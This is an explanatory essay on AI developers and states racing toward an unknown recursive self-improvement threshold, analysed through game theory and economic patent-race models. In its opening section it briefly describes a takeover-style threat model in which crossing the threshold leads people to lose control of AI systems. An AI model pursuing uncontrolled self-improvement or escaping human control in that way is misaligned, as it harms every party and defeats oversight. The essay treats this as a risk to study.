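# AI races when the self-improvement threshold is at an unknown distance

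## What the self-improvement threshold is and what racers do not know

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, so that human intelligence "would be left far behind". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still calls the prospect speculative, but companies are pursuing it. The game theorist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, lists several startups in the field, including Recursive, alongside the largest AI developers. Nobody knows how far away the self-improvement threshold is, or whether it exists, but developers and states are racing towards it.

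### The feedback loop

A laboratory uses its current AI to write code, run experiments and try out ideas. The ideas that work go into the next AI, which does the same work better. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more effort than the last.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two forces interact. Suppose each new model lets a laboratory test 10 percent more ideas a month with the same staff and computers. If the next improvement of equal size takes 20 percent more ideas to find, each round lasts about 9 percent longer than the one before, and progress slows. If it takes only 5 percent more ideas, each round is shorter, and progress speeds up even with the same staff and computers. The self-improvement threshold, or simply the threshold, is the point beyond which AI-driven research sustains its own acceleration in this way. A software intelligence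 explosion is such an acceleration with no added computing hardware or human researchers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses the balance as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above one, each gain in research ability leads to a larger gain.

Automating research and crossing the threshold are different events. Good assumed that machines able to design machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that this need not happen if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if research has to wait for scarce computing power or data. Progress at a laboratory could therefore slow down even after it had no human researchers left. Progress could also begin to accelerate while people still do part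 of the research, provided they do not hold up the rest.

Developers reported in 2026 that AI sped up their research but did not yet do it without people. In June Anthropic described handing a growing share of its development work to its Claude models, which by then wrote most of the company's code. People still chose the goals, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full self-improvement as neither achieved nor inevitable. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks while people set priorities and judge results. On the same day OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he strongly expected the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

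These accounts come from the companies themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that Anthropic issued its warning about a week after filing confidentially for a stock market listing, and that some observers suspected hype. Conitzer thinks scepticism about such companies is healthy, but wonders whether any firm would choose to advertise how much damage its product can do.

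### Five unknowns

Nobody has established that a threshold exists. Anthropic's list of possible futures includes one in which the trend stalls, either because larger models do not develop good research judgement or because chips and electricity run short, though the company thinks this unlikely. Outside the companies, opinion is more divided. At a July 2025 workshop on automated AI research held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET), experts reached no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off.

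If there is a self-improvement threshold, its location is hard to specify even in principle. In Burtsev's model, it depends on how much a better model helps research, how much of that help survives testing and reaches the next model, and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Two laboratories with equally capable models could therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold, and a benchmark score alone does not measure the remaining distance. The threshold can also move. A new kind of model architecture might make more easy improvements available, and laboratories that learn from one another might cross together when none would have crossed alone.

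Crossing the threshold could bring a prize, a disaster or both. A prize threshold gives a large advantage to whoever crosses first, such as a lead in AI that grows faster than rivals can close it. A disaster threshold harms every racer, whoever crosses it, for instance because people lose control of the resulting systems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. It treats the winner's advantage and the harm from an uncontrolled system as separate quantities, and allows the harm to exceed the advantage. A prize gives racers a reason to speed up, but if crossing would be a disaster, a rival's speed endangers everyone, including the rival.

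Expectations about the outcome vary widely. In October 2026, Conitzer took part in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement would be acceptable. The proposals ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring that the resulting AI would not spread through the universe by space probe. He concluded that the participants had different scenarios in mind. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, confined mostly to computers. Others pictured machines that build factories and act in the physical world, or systems whose thinking people could no longer follow. Conitzer doubts that anyone has a sound method for deciding between these scenarios. Anthropic expects that for most people the pace of change would still depend on slower things, such as drug trials and elections, even if research inside the laboratory ran at the speed of its computers.

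Racers also know little about how far their rivals have come. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival's public products lag behind its internal models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats this gap between private and public capability as a distinct feature of the race. Outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose, and the companies have reason to disclose little. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI systems, had extensive access to internal data when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could accelerate other developers.

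Even a racer that crossed the threshold might not notice. Burtsev points out that a system just past it may look like one that is merely improving quickly, because the self-amplifying part of the growth starts out small. The reverse mistake is just as easy, since more computers and staff can produce rapid progress without self-amplification. A milder version of this problem has already come up with Anthropic's early warning threshold for the risks of automated research, which is a marker in the company's safety policy and separate from the self-improvement threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the marker. If specialists with access to internal data cannot settle whether a company has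 passed a threshold it defined itself, it will be harder still to tell whether a racer has passed one that nobody defined. More data may not help much either. CSET's workshop found that experts disagree partly because they hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can interpret the same new figures differently.

### Threshold, position and conduct information

Whether better measurement would help depends on what it reveals and to whom. Threshold information is evidence about where the threshold lies, such as an estimate of how much each improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. Position information is evidence about how far each racer has advanced, such as a test of a company's unreleased models. Conduct information is evidence about whether a rival has actually slowed or stopped, such as an inspection of its data centres.

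Uncertainty about the threshold and uncertainty about rivals affect different decisions. Evidence that the threshold is close could frighten a racer that expects a disaster and spur on one that expects a prize. Evidence that a rival is close could have the opposite effect on either racer, depending on whether that racer is ahead or behind. A company can't learn from either kind of evidence whether a rival that promised to stop has stopped. Anthropic identifies this last problem as the obstacle to any joint pause, because developers can hide the training of a model far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and whoever secretly continues may take the lead.

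A single publication can also reveal more than one kind of information. When a laboratory announces how much of its research AI now does (its degree of research automation), governments may learn something about the distance to the threshold, while competitors learn where that laboratory stands and perhaps how it got there. Anthropic's redactions make sense because evidence that would have helped the public judge the danger would also have helped rivals catch up.

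*Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets each firm choose any development speed between zero and a maximum, so a firm can slow down without stopping. Racing means developing at full speed, pausing means stopping for a time, and pacing means deliberately keeping development slow enough for safety work to keep up.

### Some terms from probability and game theory

A hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time or progress, that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Someone who rolls a die once a minute until a six comes up faces a hazard rate of one in six per minute. A racer who does not know the distance to a threshold can use a hazard rate to weigh the risk of each step. If the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten steps, the chance of crossing it is one in ten at the first step. If nothing happens, the chance rises to one in nine at the second step, and a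 racer who reaches the tenth without crossing is certain to cross there. Other beliefs about the distance produce other patterns, including a constant hazard rate, under which a racer learns nothing about the risk of the next step from getting through the earlier ones safely. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a hazard rate to model two firms whose technology might destroy both their businesses. The risk they face at each step works as if crossing an unseen threshold caused the disaster.

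The remaining terms concern how one racer's choice depends on another's. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. For example, when everyone drives on the right, no driver does better by switching to the left alone. A small game from Conitzer illustrates the other terms. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives the starter a benefit of 1 and causes some expected damage to both players. The table shows one player's payoff under four assumptions about that damage; the rival's payoffs mirror it.

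| Expected damage to each player | Both start | Player starts alone | Rival starts alone | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 for each start | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 3/4 for each start | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| 3/2 for each start | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| 3/2 in total, whether one or both start | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a player best whatever the other does. If each start does damage of 3/4 to both players, starting is dominant. It yields 1/4 instead of 0 against a rival that holds back, and −1/2 instead of −3/4 against one that starts. This case is also a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players follow their dominant strategies and end up worse off than if neither had. Here each loses 1/2 when both start and nothing when both hold back. If the damage is 1/4, starting is still dominant, but both players gain when both start.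 If the damage is 3/2, holding back is dominant because a player that starts loses more than it gains.

In the bottom row, the damage is the same whether one player starts or both do, as it would be if self-improvement either always ended in catastrophe or never did. Neither choice is dominant, because a player does best to hold back if the rival holds back and to start if the rival starts. This is a coordination game, with more than one equilibrium, and each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other loses nothing more by lighting some too, although both would be better off if neither did.

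Players in a coordination game need confidence that the other will hold back, but players in a prisoner's dilemma need some means of enforcement, because each would start even if certain of the other's restraint. Public statements do not show which game the companies are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. A player in a coordination game would say this, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma also gains when rivals stop, and so has reason to sound willing. Racers who estimate the damage differently may also disagree about which game they are playing. Conitzer's players choose only once, at a moment they can recognise, whereas real developers choose their speed over years and learn as they go.

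### What the evidence has to answer

One question is whether uncertainty about the threshold leads developers and states to spend too much too early, and whether they can tell when caution becomes urgent. Another is whether better measurement of research automation would calm the race or intensify it.

Mathematical race models can show what conduct follows from a set of assumptions, and models of information can show what changes when a player learns something new, but neither can establish that the assumptions fit AI. Growth models with estimated numbers address more directly whether the threshold exists and how far away it is, though Burtsev cautions that several of the quantities that matter most have no direct empirical estimates yet. In laboratory experiments, researchers can observe how real people act when a threshold is hidden and vary one condition at a time, but the stakes are far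 smaller than a company's or a state's. Historical races had comparable stakes, but there are only a handful of them, and they were over weapons and rockets, which could not do research. Measurements inside AI companies come closest to observing the self-improvement loop, but they are limited by what the companies allow outsiders to see and publish. We can observe what companies and governments do when restraint has a downside, though we can seldom tell which of the five unknowns influenced them. Policy proposals specify who would measure what and what would happen next, but they don't show whether these measures would work until someone tries them.

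## Race models in which the discovery date is random

Between 1979 and 1982, economists published a series of models in which firms race to make the same discovery. The first to succeed wins a patent or a dominant market position, and in most versions the others get nothing. The discovery date is random, and spending more on research and development (R&D) only raises a firm's hazard rate of discovery. The economists wanted to know whether rivalry speeds up invention and whether it wastes money, and their answers are directly relevant to whether AI developers spend too much too early.

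### What a place in the race is worth

In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for its whole research programme at the start. Lee and Wilde's reply of the same title (1980) lets firms pay as they go and stop paying once somebody wins. Vickers's Oxford thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), puts these and later models into a common notation, which makes the Lee and Wilde version easy to derive.

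Suppose a firm chooses a hazard rate h, which costs it c(h) a year. The prize is V, the rival's hazard rate is a, and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which waiting reduces the value of money. Let W be the value of still being in the race. Over a short interval dt, the firm wins V with probability h·dt and pays c(h)·dt. With probability a·dt the rival wins, and the firm's place becomes worthless. If neither happens, the firm is back where it was, with a place worth W, less the fraction r·dt that waiting has cost it. Adding these up gives W = (hV − c(h))dt + (1 − (r + h + a)dt)W, and therefore

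W = (hV − c(h)) / (r + h + a)

The numerator is the firm's expected yearly income while the race lasts, which is its yearly chance of winning times the prize, minus its yearly spending. The denominator is the sum of the firm's discount rate, its own yearly chance of winning and its rival's, because discounting shrinks that income and a win by either firm ends it.

A firm that raises its hazard rate h faces a marginal cost of c′(h). Success brings the firm V but ends the race, so the firm gives up W, the value of continuing. It therefore raises h until c′(h) = V − W.

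### Why racers spend too much

In this example, the prize is 100, the discount rate is 0.1 and a hazard rate of h costs a firm 100h² a year. If two identical firms each maximise their own value given the other's hazard rate, the condition above becomes 300h² − 80h − 10 = 0, and each chooses a hazard rate of about 0.36. If they agreed on a common rate to maximise their combined value, the condition would be 20h² + 2h − 1 = 0, and each would choose about 0.18. The table also shows what happens if one firm breaks the agreement by returning to 0.36.

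| | Firm's hazard rate | Rival's hazard rate | Expected years to discovery | Firm's value | Rival's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 28 | 28 |
| Both hold back | 0.18 | 0.18 | 2.8 | 32 | 32 |
| Firm races, rival holds back | 0.36 | 0.18 | 1.9 | 36 | 23 |

If the firms can choose only these two speeds, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing earns a firm 36 instead of 32 against a rival that holds back, and 28 instead of 23 against one that races. Each firm wins half the time whether both race or both hold back. When both race, the prize arrives sooner, which raises its present value to each firm from about 39 to 44. But the present value of each firm's expected spending rises from 7 to 16, so both are worse off than if both had held back.

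The excess arises because when one firm makes the discovery, the other loses its place in the race, which is worth W. Each firm counts only the loss of its own place, so it raises h until c′(h) = V − W. Two firms acting together would count both places and stop earlier, at c′(h) = V − 2W. Ignorance of the finishing date does not cause the excess, since each firm in the example overspends even though it knows its odds exactly.

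Adding rivals increases total effort, but the effect on each firm's investment depends on when the firm pays. Loury found that each firm invests less as rivals multiply, although the first discovery still comes sooner. Firms in his model pay everything in advance, so a new rival lowers each firm's chance of winning without reducing its costs. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms pay until someone makes the discovery. A new rival therefore also shortens the time for which they pay, and each firm invests more. In the example, a firm alone would choose a hazard rate of 0.23, two firms choose 0.36 each and three choose 0.41 each. AI developers bear both kinds of cost, since they commit to data centres in advance and pay researchers as they go. Vickers combined the two and could not say in general whether an extra rival makes each firm spend more or less.

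### When haste is worth having

A level of investment that is excessive for the firms may be right for society as a whole. Loury found that each firm invests too much, but he assumed that the prize is worth the same to society as to the winner. Vickers thought it reasonable to suppose that society gains more, since a patent holder keeps its price up and so restricts the use of the invention. In the example, suppose that the discovery is worth 330 to society, including the 100 that the winner captures. The racers' hazard rate of 0.36 is then almost exactly the best one for society, and if the discovery is worth more than 330, a higher rate would be better.

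Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise concluded that competition in research can push innovation beyond the socially best level. They also found that firms may research too fast while choosing projects that carry too little risk. For AI, competition could produce too little research or too much. A system that speeds up medicine could be worth far more to the public than to its maker, but a disaster that strikes every racer could make the discovery's social value negative, and then any effort to reach it would be excessive.

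The size of the excess also depends on what the loser receives. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, allowed losers to imitate the winner for a smaller reward, and found that a larger reward for imitators makes every firm work less hard. In the example, giving the firm a payoff L instead of nothing when its rival wins adds a·L to the numerator of the formula.

| Loser's payoff | Hazard rate when both race | Hazard rate that is best for the pair | Each firm's value when both race | Each firm's value at the best rate |
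|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 52 | 52 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 28 | 32 |
| −50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 | 13 |

If the loser can copy half the winner's gain, the race does the firms almost no harm. If the loser ends up worse off than before the race, as a state might if its enemy gained a decisive weapon, the racers put in more than four times the effort that would be best for them and use up the entire value of the contest. Neither can escape by dropping out, because a racer that stopped while its rival continued at 0.50 would face an expected loss of about 42. The harm therefore depends heavily on the winner's advantage, which section one listed among the unknowns. Developers who think that rivals could soon copy a self-improving system have much less reason to hurry than developers who expect the first one to shut them out for good.

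### When a small lead ends the race

In all these models a firm's chance of success depends on its current effort and not on its past work, so no firm can be ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) lets past work affect that chance. Each firm works at a fixed intensity, and its hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on the project. One firm enters slightly before the other. The project is profitable for a single firm, but if two firms pursued it to the end, both would expect to lose money.

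The later firm quits at once in the only equilibrium, however short the leader's head start. If both carried on, the leader would always have more experience, so it would be the first to reach the point where staying would not lose it money even if its rival never quit. The leader would certainly stay from then on, so the follower, which would still lose money if neither firm quit, would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything in the meantime. This holds even if the follower's chance of making the discovery would have been almost as good as the leader's, because the follower could never become the favourite.

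*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) studies a race without luck. Two players take turns putting effort into reaching a finishing line that both can see. Usually one player gives up because it knows that any reasonable effort would be outdone, and the other proceeds as if it had no rival. The player that continues need not be the one nearer the line. It may value the prize more, be more patient or need less effort to make progress. Vickers's thesis reports related work with Harris on a race in which one player cares only about stopping the other from winning. This purely defensive aim gives the player a strategic advantage, and it can deter a rival that is otherwise better placed. Governments that want advanced AI mainly to stop an adversary from getting it first are in something like this position.

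If these results carried over to AI, a visible leader's rivals would soon drop out and the leader could slow down. But a lead deters followers only if they have no realistic chance of overtaking the leader, and they do have one when the discovery date is random.

### How luck keeps laggards in

Fudenberg and colleagues showed that a follower can overtake the leader when firms must make a preliminary invention before starting on the final one. The firm with less experience may be lucky and finish the first stage first. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower may quit at the start, compete for a time, or compete until the leader makes the preliminary invention. Secrecy can have a similar effect. If firms observe each other's spending only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to zero, a tiny lead again decides the race.

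In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) let firms vary their effort during the race, and found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. Vickers had computed a small case in his thesis, in which the winner is the first to complete three steps and each firm's effort is its hazard rate for completing the next step. The prize is 1, the cost per unit of time is half the square of effort, and there is no discounting. The winning probabilities in the table follow from the efforts he computed.

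| Steps left, leader and follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (level) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 2 and 2 (level) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 and 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |

A firm two steps behind still makes some effort for its 6 percent chance of winning, because the leader may be stuck on its last step for a long time and the first small amount of effort costs almost nothing under this cost function. A firm with large fixed costs might well drop out instead.

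Firms work hardest when they are level with one step left each. A leader with one step left and a rival three steps from the end works at only a quarter of that rate. This suggests that firms can be cautious with a comfortable lead but not in a close race near the end. But Vickers's model exaggerates the effect because it has no discounting, so the leader loses nothing by waiting and would work very slowly if it had no rival. An AI company with investors to pay would slow down less.

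Zizzo tested the 1987 model in a laboratory experiment, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, and real people didn't follow the pattern closely either. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the race did not turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widened. Players who were level did invest more when closer to the end, but that may only have reflected a general tendency to invest more after making progress. The claim that laggards become discouraged therefore has weaker support than the over-investment result, at least as a prediction of behaviour.

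### How well the random finish fits AI

A constant hazard rate can represent a hidden threshold. In Reinganum's model, each firm accumulates knowledge until it has enough to succeed, but nobody knows how much is enough. However much a firm has accumulated without success, the next unit of knowledge is equally likely to complete the project. Reinganum called this an extremely "diffuse" belief, meaning one that doesn't single out any range of knowledge as the likely location of the threshold. It is a reasonable way to represent a developer who has no idea how far off the self-improvement threshold is.

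It also has the strange consequence that past work doesn't bring the discovery any closer, a property known as memorylessness. The two racers in the example expect a discovery in 1.4 years. If they work for five years and find nothing, they still expect to wait another 1.4 years, and a newcomer who matched their effort would have the same chance as they do. Vickers objected that a contest like this is not really a race, as did Fudenberg and colleagues. Reinganum allowed her firms to adjust their effort to everyone's accumulated knowledge, but found that in equilibrium their effort depends only on the date.

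AI research does not look memoryless. Developers use earlier models to help build new ones, and a company starting today without chips, data or experienced staff would have worse prospects than the established laboratories. Assuming memorylessness also excludes two of the things that matter most here. If the hazard rate depends only on current effort, caution never becomes more urgent over time. Measuring how much research AI systems now do also could not help anyone judge the remaining distance, because past progress is unrelated to it.

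Effort can depend on the date, however. In Reinganum's model, firms cannot win the prize after a final date, and they work harder as it approaches. Vickers traced part of this increase to Reinganum's odd assumption that waiting reduces the cost of research but not the value of the prize. Correcting this and removing the final date gives the same constant effort as in Lee and Wilde's model. If the final date stays, firms still work harder as it approaches, because a place in the race is worth less as time runs out, so a firm has less to lose by ending the race with a success. In the example, each firm's hazard rate would climb from 0.36 towards 0.50. A developer that believed it would lose its chance to reach the threshold on a known date would have the same reason to rush.

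The models also assume that each firm's luck is independent, so a second firm working at the same rate halves the expected wait. The second firm adds less if both follow the same approach. Vickers introduced a measure, from 0 to 1, of how closely the firms' luck is linked. At 0.5, a second firm shortens the expected wait by about 29 percent instead of 50. A small difference in effort also has a larger effect on who wins. A firm that works 10 percent harder than its only rival wins about 55 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent when their luck is independent. At 1, the firm with more knowledge always wins.

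If the racers' luck is perfectly linked, the threshold is at the same unknown distance for everyone. The racers don't know when the race will end, but they know that whoever is ahead at that moment will win. Fudenberg and Koh treat disaster this way in *Racing to Ruin*, where only the leader's technology determines whether anyone crosses the threshold. Vickers noted that perfectly linked luck is in many ways like having no uncertainty, so the models in which a lead drives out the follower become relevant again. The AI race probably lies between this case and independent luck. Large developers use similar methods, which links their luck, but laboratories with equally capable models may be at different distances from self-improvement, and a laggard could hope to find a shortcut.

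The assumption that fits AI worst is that everyone knows the odds of discovery. Reinganum's firms may have subjective beliefs about how much knowledge they need, but they all share the same beliefs. Experts on automated research disagree even about whether progress will accelerate or level off. In *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, Hussain (2005) built on an observation by the economist Jay Pil Choi to point out that a known hazard rate also implies that the discovery is possible. Hussain thought this assumption suited the 1970s race to make synthetic human insulin for the drug company Eli Lilly. The race had four stages, and the scientists considered each one feasible but could not say how long it would take.

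Hussain's contrasting case is cold fusion. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced fusion energy at room temperature. They had not checked their experiment first, because they feared that a rival team was about to beat them. Other laboratories rushed to repeat it, most of them failed, and research fell away as scientists concluded that the effect probably did not exist. In a memoryless race with a known hazard rate, those scientists would have had no reason to give up, because each failure would have left their prospects unchanged.

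## Race models in which the difficulty itself is unknown

Firms that are unsure whether a project is feasible can learn from failure, as the cold fusion researchers did. Choi's *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (1991) studies a race between firms that do not know how hard the project is and have to judge it from their own and their rivals' progress. This changes how a firm should react to a rival's success and gives firms a reason to slow down or quit even when they are not behind.

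### What silence and success do to belief

Suppose two firms think that a project has a 50 percent chance of being feasible. If it is, each firm succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year, so the two together succeed at a rate of 1 a year. If it isn't, neither ever will. Each firm sees at once when the other succeeds. A feasible project produces nothing for t years with probability e^(−t), while an infeasible one is certain to produce nothing. Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the belief that the project is feasible after t years of silence:

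belief = 0.5e^(−t) / (0.5e^(−t) + 0.5)

The belief falls to about 27 percent after one year and about 12 percent after two. One visible success raises it to 100 percent. Each firm learns from its rival's failures as well as its own, so a firm working alone would need two years to become as doubtful as these two are after one.

Choi pointed out that a rival's success at an intermediate stage therefore hurts a firm, because the rival is now ahead, but also encourages it, because the success suggests that the task is easier than the firm feared. Earlier models included only the first effect.

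To compare the two effects, suppose that the project in the example is the first of two stages, and that everyone knows the second is feasible and each firm completes it at a rate of 0.5 a year. Ignoring costs and assuming that neither firm quits, each firm would win a feasible race half the time while they are level, so its chance of winning is half the probability it assigns to the project being feasible. Once the rival has finished the first stage, the firm must complete two steps before the rival completes one, which it does a quarter of the time. The rival's breakthrough therefore lowers the firm's chance of winning if the firm was more than 50 percent confident that the project was feasible, and raises it if the firm was less confident than that. A firm that was 80 percent confident sees its chance drop from 40 percent to 25. After a year without a breakthrough, it is only 27 percent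 confident, and the same news raises its chance from 13 percent to 25.

Uncertainty about the difficulty can reverse the result of Fudenberg and his colleagues that a small lead drives the follower out. Hussain explains that the follower in Choi's race may speed up when the leader advances, because the leader has shown that progress is possible.

Whether the follower stays in the race depends on the prize. *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) derives the smallest prize that keeps the follower in a two-stage race where firms see each other's results and can stop and restart at will. If a feasible project gives each firm a 10 percent chance of success per period, the formula implies that the follower stays only when the prize is worth at least 33 times the cost of one period's work. A prize just above this minimum can produce less research than one just below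 it, because whoever succeeds in the first stage will then face a rival in the second. Firms give up on the first stage when their belief that the project is feasible falls to 58 percent if the prize is just above the minimum, but to 44 percent if it is just below.

In 1986 the physicists Bednorz and Müller announced a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at 35 kelvin, which had seemed impossible at that temperature. Reports at a New York conference of materials that did so at about 90 kelvin then encouraged hundreds of scientists to rush into the research. AI has a smaller example. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

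How much a success should encourage rivals depends on what it proves. In the example, a success removes all the uncertainty, because only the first stage was in doubt. But when a laboratory automates one kind of research task, it shows only that others can automate that task too, not that the self-improvement threshold exists. Rivals who treat the automation as proof of the threshold will react too strongly.

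### How pessimism slows a race

In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997), firms adjust their spending as their beliefs about the difficulty change. As time passes without success, they become more pessimistic, spend less and may leave the race.

In the one-stage version of the example, if the prize is 100 and staying in costs a firm 10 a year, the firm's expected yearly income is its belief that the project can work times 0.5 times 100. That covers the cost until the belief falls to 20 percent, which takes about 1.4 years. Both firms then quit, although one in five of the projects they abandon would have worked.

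In a related model, Hussain found that a firm's effort equals the probability it assigns to the innovation being feasible, multiplied by the effort it would make if it were certain. Doubt therefore lowers spending at every date. Hussain's firms never stop entirely because they have no fixed costs, whereas Malueg and Tsutsui's firms must pay a fixed cost to stay in the race. A few physicists likewise kept working on cold fusion after most of their colleagues had left.

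With more rivals, the race starts faster and fades sooner. For a given belief, an extra competitor makes each firm work harder, as in Lee and Wilde's race. But when more firms fail at the same time, the evidence against the project is stronger. With three firms in the example, belief falls to 18 percent after a year without success, instead of 27. In Hussain's limiting case, with free entry and no fixed costs, the race lasts only an instant.

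In these models, as before, rivalry makes firms spend too much. They concentrate the spending at the start, when they are hopeful because nobody yet has evidence that the project might be impossible. But firms may also do too little. Dosis and Muthoo's firms can let a rival pay for the early experiments and join in if they succeed, so when the prize is large they may abandon research that would be worth continuing. In an earlier passage that Dosis and Muthoo quote, Choi suggested that every firm might prefer the others to enter first. He also suggested that a firm that had dropped out might return once the remaining one succeeded, so a race that has gone quiet can restart quickly.

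A firm can also use its own failures to discourage a rival that sees them. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models two firms that choose between an established method and a new one that may be useless. If the winner takes most of the reward, the weaker firm keeps trying the new method for longer than its own chances of success justify. Each failure lowers both firms' belief that the new method works, so the stronger firm gives up on it sooner.

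AI developers have had a steady run of partial successes, so the discouragement that Malueg and Tsutsui describe has had little chance to build up. It would matter more if progress stalled for a few years and developers had to decide whether the stall was temporary.

### Why a firm may hide its success

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) drops the assumption, made in all of the above, that a firm that has announced nothing has not succeeded. In its race, the first stage may be impossible, and a firm that solves it can announce the solution or keep it secret. Announcing it earns a reward, for instance through a patent, but also gives the rival the solution, and both firms then compete for the final product. A firm that keeps the secret can work on the final product alone, but risks the rival solving the first stage too and claiming half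 the reward. Neither firm can see whether the other has quit.

In the only symmetric equilibrium, a firm announces an early success, conceals a later one, and quits if it has had no success by a certain date. Early on, the rival will keep searching for a long time and may well succeed, so the firm takes its reward while it can. Near the quitting date, the rival is about to give up. From an announcement, it would learn that the stage is solvable, and it would no longer have to solve the stage itself, so the firm keeps quiet and waits for it to leave. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) had reached a similar conclusion about early and late successes.

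In Song and Zhao's numerical example, research is expensive, a feasible first stage takes one firm a year on average, and the firms start out 80 percent confident that the stage is feasible. They announce any success in the first five weeks and hide any success in the following ten. If neither has succeeded by then, they quit, having put in 0.59 years of work between them. A single firm would persist for 0.69 years, which raises the chance of solving the stage from about 36 percent to 40 percent. Competition makes the firms give up sooner because each fears that the other already has the answer. When Song and Zhao cut the cost of research to a quarter, the two firms persist slightly longer than a single firm would, because neither can tell whether the other's silence means failure.

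Firms lose confidence more slowly when their rivals can hide success. If each firm in the one-stage example expected its rival to hide any success, it could learn only from its own failures, and after a year with no news of success it would be 38 percent confident instead of 27. Firms in Song and Zhao's model learn a little more, because they would have seen a rival win if it had solved both stages.

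This result depends on how the reward is divided between the two stages. A firm will announce anything only if the first-stage reward multiplied by the first-stage success rate exceeds the same product for the second stage. If nearly all the value of self-improvement goes to the first developer to cross the threshold, that condition fails, and developers would have reason to hide intermediate successes from the start. However, investors and customers reward AI companies for progress along the way.

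Other models give firms different reasons to disclose their results. Gill (2008), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, found that a leader may publish a result to show its commitment and push a rival out. In Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, a firm gains from revealing a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival has not already revealed one. Dosis and Muthoo suggest a rule that covers much of this behavior: firms will want to announce a success if it would drive the laggard out and hide it otherwise. But Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, argue that firms keep quiet about dead ends because they benefit when competitors work in the wrong direction.

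Outsiders who try to estimate the distance to the self-improvement threshold therefore see a biased sample. If a laboratory announces nothing for a year, it may have failed, or it may have succeeded and decided to wait.

### Learning in private before an irreversible step

In the models discussed so far, firms learn about a project by trying to complete it. A developer may instead test whether a step is worth taking before deciding whether to take it. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied when a single decision-maker should stop gathering evidence and act. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, added a competitor and called the result a strategic Wald problem.

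In Bai's model, each of two players can take a risky action, take a safe one, or pay to learn more. The risky action makes money if conditions are good and loses money if they are bad, and in both cases the first player to take it does better than the second. Neither player can see what the other has learned or done. Bai gives the example of a company deciding whether to mass-produce a self-driving car.

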